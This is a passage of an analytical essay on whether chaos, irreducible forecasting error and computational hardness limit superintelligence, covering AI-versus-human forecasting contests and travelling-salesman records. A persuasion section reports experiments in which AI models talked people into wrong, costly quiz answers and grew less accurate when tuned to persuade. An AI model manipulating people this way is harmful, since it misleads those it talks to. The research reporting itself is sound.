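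This is a strong reply for any task in which the agent can change course along the way. Instability may even favour machines, because the agent has to react before the error grows too large. The tilt of a stick balanced upright on a fingertip grows exponentially, as errors do in a chaotic system, although the stick itself isn't chaotic. The shorter the stick, the faster the tilt grows. In the fifth of a second a person might take to react, the tilt of a broom a metre and a half long will less than double, while that of a 15-centimetre pencil will grow about sevenfold. People can balance the broom but not the pencil, while a machine that reacts in a few milliseconds can balance both.

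Making new observations doesn't help with decisions that nobody can revise. A ship's captain can alter course every hour, but the builders of a sea wall have to choose its height years before the storm. Making new observations also requires sensors in the right place and a way to act on their readings, which may be expensive.

### Steering and avoiding

An agent that can act on a chaotic system may not need to predict it. One reader replied to Heninger and Johnson that an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, away from the more chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that its calculation concerns a table with no player, so it shows nothing about how skilled a player can become, even a human one.

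The objection is right about the calculation, because twelve bounces is the limit for predicting an untouched ball, and a good player touches it often. But Heninger had already observed that players improve by avoiding the chaos and practising where the game is more predictable. Both sides are therefore partly right, since skill still matters even though chaos makes part of the table useless to every player.

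Chaos can also let an agent steer a system with little effort, because small pushes have large effects. In Guinn's rule, shifting x by about 0.00002 now changes its value twenty steps later by roughly 1. But the agent has to know x to about that precision to aim the push, so it can't steer further ahead than it can forecast. It also needs some way to push, which even a perfect three-day forecast of a hurricane doesn't provide.

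To have an advantage in a contest, an agent only needs to predict further ahead than its opponent. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but not enough to stop it outsmarting humanity. The same limits apply to humans, so chaos by itself doesn't favour them. Whether the machine would win depends on how much better it is at the things that remain predictable.

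The same replies weaken the argument about manipulation. A good salesperson watches the customer's face and changes approach when something isn't working, so they don't need to predict the whole conversation in advance. An AI could do this too, even if the customer's brain is thoroughly chaotic. Chaos may rule out using a single remark to control someone precisely over a long period. The AI would then have to keep talking to the person, who could walk away.

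## Whether people already forecast and persuade about as well as possible

Narayanan and Kapoor defend premise 5, that people already perform close to the ceiling, by attributing most of the remaining error in many tasks to randomness. They therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander disagrees with most of their views but admits he has found no decisive refutation of this one.

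Because the claim is about "trained humans" and "geopolitical" forecasting, comparisons with the general public and forecasts of sport or share prices don't test it. The word "meaningfully" means the claim could still be true if AI had a small lead, although a small lead can matter a lot in some contests.

Researchers had reasons to expect machines to struggle with forecasting social and political events. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock call geopolitical forecasting "algorithm-unfriendly" because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases a new one resembles. Kapoor came to the subject through doctoral research on how poorly AI predicts social outcomes. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he says that he and a collaborator found major flaws in the methods behind published models for predicting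 civil wars.

### The error that nobody can remove

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible forecaster would have with a given body of information. We can see it most easily with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster says q. With probability p the event occurs and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

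p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't contain q, so the forecaster can't change it, and it is the lowest expected score possible. The second term is the penalty for missing the true probability, and it disappears only when q equals p. If p is 0.3 and the forecaster says 0.4, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still score 0.21, an improvement of less than 5 per cent. If most human forecasts are like this one, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people already forecast about as well as possible.

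But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that 30 per cent is the right figure for anyone who has read only the national polls, and that a forecaster could also learn from a party's accounts whether its campaign is in trouble. Half the time the accounts would raise the chance of a win to 50 per cent, and half the time they would lower it to 10. The floor for someone who reads them is 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, or 0.17 on average. Reading the accounts therefore lowers the expected score by 0.04, four times as much as correcting the forecast from 0.4 to 0.3. In general, the floor falls by the variance of the new probabilities. So someone who reads the accounts can remove some of the error that nobody could remove using the polls alone.

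AI forecasters read more than human forecasters do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a system from Preseen, an AI forecasting company de Neufville works with, that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. These sources were public, but few people would go to the trouble of reading them. De Neufville estimates needing a week for research and analysis that an AI can do in half an hour. Some of the error that looks random to human forecasters may therefore come from documents they had no time to read.

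We also can't find the floor by checking whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30 per cent likely happen 30 per cent of the time. The poll reader in the example is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, when a better score of 0.17 was possible.

### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known demonstration that even the best possible forecasts can have large errors. Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* how they gave researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

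The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best entries had about 20 per cent less squared error than guessing the average for everyone when predicting grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent less for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

When so many teams get similar results with different methods, they have probably extracted most of what the data could give them. But that limit applies only to those data. In a follow-up, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They attributed the failures partly to things the survey hadn't or couldn't have measured, and partly to the difficulty of learning complicated patterns from a few thousand cases. Another agent could overcome the second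 problem with more cases, and some of the first with better questions.

The challenge shows that clever methods can gain very little over simple ones in predicting individual lives. But it mainly compared statistical methods with each other, so we can't use it to judge whether human experts were near the limit. We need contests between people and machines for that.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

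ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which the institute generates automatically from records such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms and more often require judgement about a single event.

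In July 2026 the leading system was from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters and obtained a p-value of 0.41, far too high to rule out equal accuracy. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

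Models reached parity with superforecasters quickly. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still ranked superforecasters ahead of every model. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems have answered different and mostly later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for the difficulty of the questions. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

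Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that these forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from a database. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports doubts from some superforecasters. One pointed out that with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually pass the human score by luck.

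The point about teams is the most serious, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction explicitly mentions teams. ForecastBench has compared AI with the median of many individual forecasts, which is a strong benchmark but weaker than a team. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That would replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment expects the other problems to remain unless the design changes.

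### Whether the systems add anything to market prices

On market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The price is itself a forecast, since a contract that costs 36 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies about a 36 per cent chance of that event. A system could do well by copying the price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

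Dominus checked how often forecasters improve on the market. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus had corrected for running 527 tests. This standard is slightly harsh, because the benchmark's scoring uses the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days later than the price the forecasters saw. But the institute's own baseline models, which lack the competing systems' tools, were less accurate than the older price too. On an index where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the older price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating that price unchanged.

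Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Both leads are statistically significant if we ignore the other 525 tests. Dominus thinks that is fair here because other people had singled out these two entries before the analysis began. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and at least one wrote that the current price seemed about right. So copying prices alone doesn't explain the top AI result any better than it explains the human one.

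Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched but didn't beat the market at forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations referred to market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

The results from trading look very different. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. These findings are compatible because a benchmark entry has to answer every question, including the many on which the price is already about right, while a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong. Alexander adds that an AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, which no person has time to do. The profits are good evidence that the crowd was well above the floor on some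 questions, but weaker evidence that the AI judges any one question better than a top human forecaster who had studied it for a day.

### Contests against professionals

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus, avoids several of these problems. Bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same months, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to car deliveries. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

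| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. The scale is logarithmic, and on a yes-or-no question a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals. There was no clear trend over the first four seasons, and then most of the gap disappeared within a year.

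The professionals won in both 2026 seasons, but by margins that chance could easily produce. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. The improvement from spring to summer was also too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.784). With about a hundred questions a season, a modest lead for either side could go undetected. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

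Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots together. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and Preseen's AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 per cent. On 20 August, with that Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. That seems right, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions and a field with many bots gives AI many chances to finish near the top.

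### Interpreting a draw

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The claim that they equal the best humans is well supported, but the claim that they beat them depends on tournaments like the summer Cup. *ai is not normal technology* goes further, describing Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and it has not done so in FutureEval, the fairest contest so far.

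But a draw is poor evidence that people are near the limit, which is the reason they give. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the floor adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels when we compare them. If both score 0.22, neither can improve much if the floor is 0.21, but a better forecaster could nearly halve that score if the floor is 0.12.

Agreement between forecasters also doesn't show whether people already forecast about as well as possible. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster's was between 5 and 10 per cent. All three may be close to the best possible forecast, or they may all rely on the same public material and miss the same things.

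When two equally accurate forecasters often disagree, neither forecasts as well as their combined knowledge allows. If one says 0.2 and the other says 0.4, their average, 0.3, will score 0.01 better than the mean of their two scores, whether or not the event happens. (In general, the gain is a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts.) Judging by the spread of the spring results in FutureEval, the bots' and professionals' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question. Even so, averaging the two teams' forecasts would have beaten their mean score by less than one point per question. That shows some room for improvement, but very little, and it doesn't count anything that both teams missed.

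Two other kinds of evidence suggest that there is room to forecast better than people do. The first is that AI systems have matched the best human forecasters despite some basic faults. De Neufville reports that they can't always read web pages that people can read, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability. If an AI can tie with the best people while making mistakes like these, it is probably possible to forecast better than either does. How much better depends on how much the mistakes reduce accuracy, which nobody seems to have measured.

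The second is that the best forecasters sometimes make errors in the same direction year after year, which random events would not cause. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of Alexander's examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, since events with a 5 per cent chance do happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they aren't independent, because one unexpected advance can make many forecasts wrong at once. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem at all.

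Results from the next year or two should be more useful than the draw. In July 2026 Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 points on a Metaculus scale, compared with 36 for the professionals, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate AI would catch up around the end of the year and be clearly ahead by the following summer. Alexander expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI moves well past the best human teams, premise 5 is false for forecasting, and we would have less reason to trust it for other tasks that supposedly lack room for improvement. If AI stops at the level of the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor's view becomes much more likely.

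However, AI forecasting might plateau near the human level because AI systems learn from human writing and often start from market prices that people set. A plateau would be stronger evidence that people already forecast about as well as possible if the same models kept improving at other work, and if systems that never saw a market price stalled at the same point.

The subject of the questions would matter too. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches hard to predict. A plateau in forecasting football results would reveal little about whether people could better forecast wars or elections, which nobody designs to be close.

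Most of the evidence also concerns events that the forecaster can't influence. An agent choosing what to do needs conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these questions. He adds that experts still think they trail the best superforecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect, which they can't do with an election.

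Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have responded to the 2026 results. None of the titles on their list of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026, is about those results.

### Persuasion, with and without a cost

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because it concerns getting people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers often neglect this condition. They cite a Google DeepMind evaluation in which some participants only had to report whether they believed a claim. Others could at most donate a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity without an AI persuading them to.

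Most of the large experiments since then have measured opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds, and the human debaters had no special training.

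In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Such large gains from fairly simple changes show that the untrained models were not already as persuasive as they could be. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. But the experiment measured agreement with political statements, which requires no effort or sacrifice from the listener.

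*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying behaviour because it concerns candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US election, a conversation with an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. But an advertisement can't answer objections, so a skilled canvasser would have been a fairer comparison. Voting for a different candidate also isn't necessarily against a voter's interest.

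*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interest. Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers to a quiz while a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to influence their answers by text chat. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. When persuaders argued for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded about 46 per cent of the time and the humans about 35 per cent. The people who followed the bad advice earned less, so they acted against their own interest.

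This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't refute it. The stakes were small, and the human persuaders were motivated but untrained, whereas the prediction concerns trained people. The quiz-takers were also mistaken about which answer would pay, and never knowingly chose to lose money. Fraudsters rely on the same kind of mistake, so this form of persuasion is still dangerous. But getting someone to hand over their savings or help with a crime would usually mean overcoming much stronger resistance, and often the advice of friends and a bank. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment with real losses, so the strongest version of the prediction may stay untested until someone commits a real fraud of this kind.

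## Hard problems and the processing power they require

Premise 3 concerns cases where an agent has all the facts but can't finish the calculation, whereas a forecaster often fails because some facts are missing. A delivery driver with a list of addresses and an accurate map has everything needed to work out the shortest route. But if the list is long, there are too many routes to compare one by one, and a faster computer helps surprisingly little.

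### How fast the work grows

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how quickly the work of solving it grows with its size, n, such as the number of addresses on the driver's list. If the work grows as n², n³ or some other fixed power of n, the growth is polynomial. If each extra element multiplies the work by a fixed factor, the growth is exponential, as with 2^n, which doubles with every element. The table gives the time a computer would need at a billion steps a second.

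| Size, n | If the work grows as n³ | If the work grows as 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millionth of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 30 | 27 millionths of a second | 1 second |
| 50 | 125 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 70 | 343 millionths of a second | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

A computer made a million times faster can handle 5,000 elements in the time it used to spend on 50 if the work grows as n³, but only 70 if the work grows as 2^n, because a million is about 2^20. Forecasts of chaotic systems follow the same pattern as the 2^n case, since a millionfold improvement in measurement adds only a fixed number of steps to a forecast.

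The figure of 20 depends on each new element doubling the work. If each one added only 1 per cent, the work would still grow exponentially, but a million times the computing power would handle nearly 1,400 more elements. So knowing that the work grows exponentially isn't enough to tell us how much more hardware would help.

Many practical problems are NP-hard, which means that a polynomial method for any one of them would also give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. One example is the driver's problem in its general form, the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nobody knows a polynomial method that works for every set of cities, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no such method exists.

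Undecidable problems are harder still, because no program can solve every case of them, however long it runs. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) explains the best-known one, the halting problem, which is to predict whether a program will eventually stop. If we had a perfect predictor, we could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, stops if the prediction is "runs forever", and runs forever if the prediction is "stops". Either prediction would be wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot exist. For the same reason, no program can decide for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whether it has a whole-number solution.

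Undecidability doesn't determine how long the solvable problems take, though it sounds like the more serious limit. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggests that specialists may now see the early work on undecidability as a warm-up to the question of time.

### Three versions of the argument

Walsh makes the most modest version of this argument. Even exponential improvement in computers isn't enough for methods whose computing needs grow faster than exponentially, and no improvement will make an undecidable problem decidable. Walsh counts this as one more reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

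A bolder version of the argument relies on undecidable problems alone. It counts a machine as superintelligent only if the machine can solve problems that the human mind couldn't solve even in principle. No known kind of computer can systematically do that, so on this definition superintelligence is out of reach. Faster hardware doesn't help, because even tiny programs can run for an extremely long time before they stop. In one standard model of a simple computer, a machine with five internal states can take 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and one with six states can take more than 10^2879. As the number of states rises, the longest running times eventually outgrow anything a program could calculate, so an observer has no general rule for when to stop waiting.

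This reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on how it defines superintelligence. Under that definition, a machine that did in an afternoon what would take every scientist on Earth a thousand years would not count as superintelligent, because people could have done the same work in principle. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen compares this standard to imagining an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to live, which might come to understand human civilisation even though no real ant will. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

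Yampolskiy also suggests that new kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, might escape the limits. Quantum computers may be much faster on some problems, but they can't solve undecidable ones. In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) call it a misconception that quantum computers can do "hypercomputation", which means calculations that no ordinary computer could do even with unlimited time.

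Heylighen applies the argument to planning through what AI researchers call the frame problem, which he uses to mean the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter in a realistically complex world. For example, a reply of 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible versions. An agent couldn't score them all even if every particle in the universe were processing information for it. Real events don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of things that could happen next has no limit. Heylighen concludes that no AI could work out how to maximise a single goal, such as paperclip production, by calculating the consequences of everything it might do.

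The arithmetic is right, but the number of possibilities is a poor measure of difficulty. There are about 10^158 ways to arrange 100 numbered cards, far too many to try, yet a child can put the cards in order in a few minutes. The child never considers most of the arrangements, because each comparison between two cards rules out an enormous number of them at once. To show that a task is beyond any machine, we would have to rule out every such shortcut as well as exhaustive search.

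### From hard problems to weak machines

Even if most problems are hard, it takes several more steps to conclude that AI won't amount to much. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs them in order to criticise them:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can only be solved when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents.
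4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If that is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together.
8. So AI will have only small long-term consequences.

The essay accepts that the reasoning is valid but disputes the first five steps. Premise 3 depends only on the first three, which lead from the difficulty of problems to a small gap between agents. The later steps concern how much a small gap matters.

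The first step rests on a misreading of what the hardness results cover. A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns methods that give the exact answer in every case, including the worst. Few agents need such a method. A delivery firm, for example, only has to plan routes between particular addresses in a particular city, and would accept a route a few metres longer than the shortest one. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that an agent may be able to exploit a regularity in the case it faces, or avoid the problem altogether.

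The results also describe how work grows as problems become larger without limit, but every practical problem has some maximum size. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) points out that all problems up to a fixed size are trivially easy by the formal definitions. This is a technicality, since the fixed amount of work might still take longer than the age of the universe, but it means we can't tell from the theory alone whether a particular problem is feasible. We have to look at what people and machines have managed to solve.

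### What happened to the travelling salesman

The travelling-salesman problem is a good test because researchers have kept records for seventy years. Serious researchers don't solve it by checking every route one at a time. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for a laptop that does check them one at a time, at 800 million routes a second.

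In 1954 three mathematicians solved a traveling salesman problem with 49 cities. By 2006, according to the University of Waterloo, the record was 85,900 points. If the work had doubled with each added city, and computers had doubled in speed every two years, faster hardware would have added only 26 cities in those 52 years. The rest of the increase came from better methods. The 85,900-point problem came from the design of computer chips, and the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes it as the largest solved exactly.

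The South Korean case is slightly smaller but more recent, and has about 2 × 10^367,308 possible tours, far more than Heylighen's 10^2000. Even so, the researchers proved in 2025 that their tour was the shortest. The university's *korea81998 Computation* explains how. They started with a very good tour and then looked for a lower bound, a length that no tour could be shorter than. To get one, they relaxed the problem to let the traveller use fractions of a link, such as half of one road and half of another. These looser rules still allow every real tour, so the shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest real tour.

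They then added rules that all real tours obey but the fractional solution broke. Each new rule could raise the lower bound but never lower it. When progress slowed, they split the problem into two branches, for example tours that use a certain link and tours that don't. They could discard a branch as soon as its lower bound exceeded the length of the tour they already had. The proof was complete when no remaining branch could contain a shorter tour, and by then they had ruled out nearly all the tours without examining them individually.

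Finding a good tour was far easier than proving that no shorter one existed. An hour after receiving the data, Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in such searches, had a tour only 0.09 per cent longer than the best possible one. By the next day he had found the best possible tour, although nobody had yet proved it was the best. The whole project took about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors, and most of that went into the proof.

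Nobody has found a provably shortest tour for a still larger case, with 1,904,711 places around the world. But the best known tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest, according to the university's *World TSP*, so even a perfect intelligence could shorten it by less than one part in two thousand. In October 2025 a researcher cut 44 metres from the previous record, on a journey of 7.5 million kilometres. As with noughts and crosses, little room for improvement remains because the task turned out to be manageable, not because it was too hard for everyone.

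The Waterloo team needed about 250 years of processor time for a tour of 49,687 British pubs in 2018, but only 44 years for the much larger Korean case in 2025. The biggest change was in the method. The team spent longer on finding good rules and tested 16 ways of splitting each problem before choosing one, and the number of subproblems fell from more than 557,000 to 2,121. These records bear on Yampolskiy's earlier claim that, if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and improvements will come from more hardware and "not higher intelligence". The team asks whether it was lucky with the Korean example, and one case can't settle whether it was. Over seventy years, though, clever methods seem to have mattered more than hardware.

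Satisfiability is the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values meets every condition in a long list. Like the travelling salesman problem, it is NP-hard, yet programs routinely solve large cases of it to check software and make plans. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a planning program that found a solution with nearly 20 million true-or-false variables in 14.5 seconds. The second step of the reconstructed argument, that hard problems can only be solved when they are small, is therefore false as a general claim.

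Machine learning provides another example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a proof that training is NP-complete, and so NP-hard, even for a neural network with two hidden units and one output. The task in the proof is to decide whether any settings of the network would classify every example correctly. Training modern AI is practical despite this proof, because engineers don't need perfect settings and the data they use are not the worst possible.

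### Learned shortcuts and particular theorems

People designed the travelling-salesman methods by hand, but AI systems can also learn shortcuts from experience. This matters more for premise 3 because it suggests that machines won't need a person to find each shortcut.

Go is harder in theory than most NP-hard problems. As the board grows, deciding who will win from a given position may take more than polynomial time even if P = NP. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who work on them need never fear running out of work. He also mentioned that computers play Go at a superhuman level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that this example undermines his argument, because Go has the same kind of difficulty that was supposed to protect mathematicians' work. The programs haven't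 solved Go, but they have learned to judge which moves are usually good much better than people can.

Protein folding is a similar case. The technologist Ramez Naam cited it as a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially, and a program that tried every shape a protein could take would never finish. AlphaFold instead learned from structures that scientists had already measured. It helped that natural proteins are not a random sample of all possible chains. A protein that couldn't fold reliably would be of little use to a cell, so the hardest cases in theory may rarely occur in nature. But AlphaFold also needed decades of laboratory measurements, which replaced a great deal of computation and cost money to collect.

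Hardness results seem to apply most directly to mathematics. Zhang explains Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove or disprove every statement. Even if a proof exists, finding it means searching an exponentially growing number of possible arguments. Neither limit implies that any particular theorem is out of reach.

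In 2026 AI systems proved several theorems that had resisted mathematicians for years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues list some of them in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). One states that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Another is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much faster quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that an AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that a proof-checking program had certified the proof and human experts had understood it.

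These successes show that general results about the difficulty of theorem proving are almost useless for predicting which open problem will be solved next, or whether a person or a machine will solve it. They don't show that AI can prove whatever we ask it to, because we hear much less about the attempts that failed.

Some of the conjectures about hardness may be wrong. Genewein and colleagues also mention "candidate refutations" that AI systems have produced of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the work needed for the worst cases of satisfiability grows at least as fast as some fixed exponential. A correct refutation wouldn't prove that P = NP, and the work might still grow faster than any polynomial. But researchers could then push the rate of exponential growth as low as they liked, and the example of 1 per cent growth shows that the rate can matter as much as whether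 the growth is exponential.

### What remains of the frame problem

Heylighen accepts much of this. Heylighen writes that modern language models "side-stepped the frame problem" because they build a reply a few words at a time, choosing continuations that past text makes plausible, instead of listing all the possible replies and scoring them. Heylighen thinks people avoid the problem in a similar way, by using values and experience to decide what is relevant.

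Heylighen's remaining objection is that an AI pursuing one goal above everything else would have to ignore the other values it uses to judge what is relevant, so the explosion of possibilities would return. But an agent with a single goal can still use experience to decide which steps are worth considering. A Go program's only goal is to win, for example, and it examines only the moves that look promising based on its training. Heylighen may be right that a single-minded AI would make poor decisions, but the number of possible plans is not a good reason to think so.

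A weaker form of the frame problem remains. No agent, including a superintelligence, can be sure that it has found the best plan or thought of everything that could go wrong. Heuristics are also only as good as the experience they are based on. A Go program can learn from millions of games against itself, but an AI predicting how a new tax will affect a small country can't test the tax millions of times. Its sense of what is relevant will come largely from human writing about other taxes in other countries, at least until it can collect its own data.

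The argument has now shifted from processing power to premise 4, which is about how much experience an agent can get and what that experience costs.

### Problems that resist even approximation

Walsh anticipated the reply that heuristics are good enough, and answered that there will be problems "that even a super-human intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately". Complexity theory supports this, because for some NP-hard problems, guaranteeing a roughly right answer is as hard as finding the exact one.

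A variant of the travelling-salesman problem shows why. Suppose a map has n towns, with roads between some of them. Deciding whether a round trip can visit each town once using only roads is NP-hard. We give each road a length of 1 and each missing link a length of 10n + 1. If a round trip by road exists, the shortest tour has length n. A method that always came within ten times the shortest length would then return a tour no longer than 10n, which can't include a missing link. So the approximate method would answer the exact question of whether a round trip by road exists. The same argument works for any other factor.

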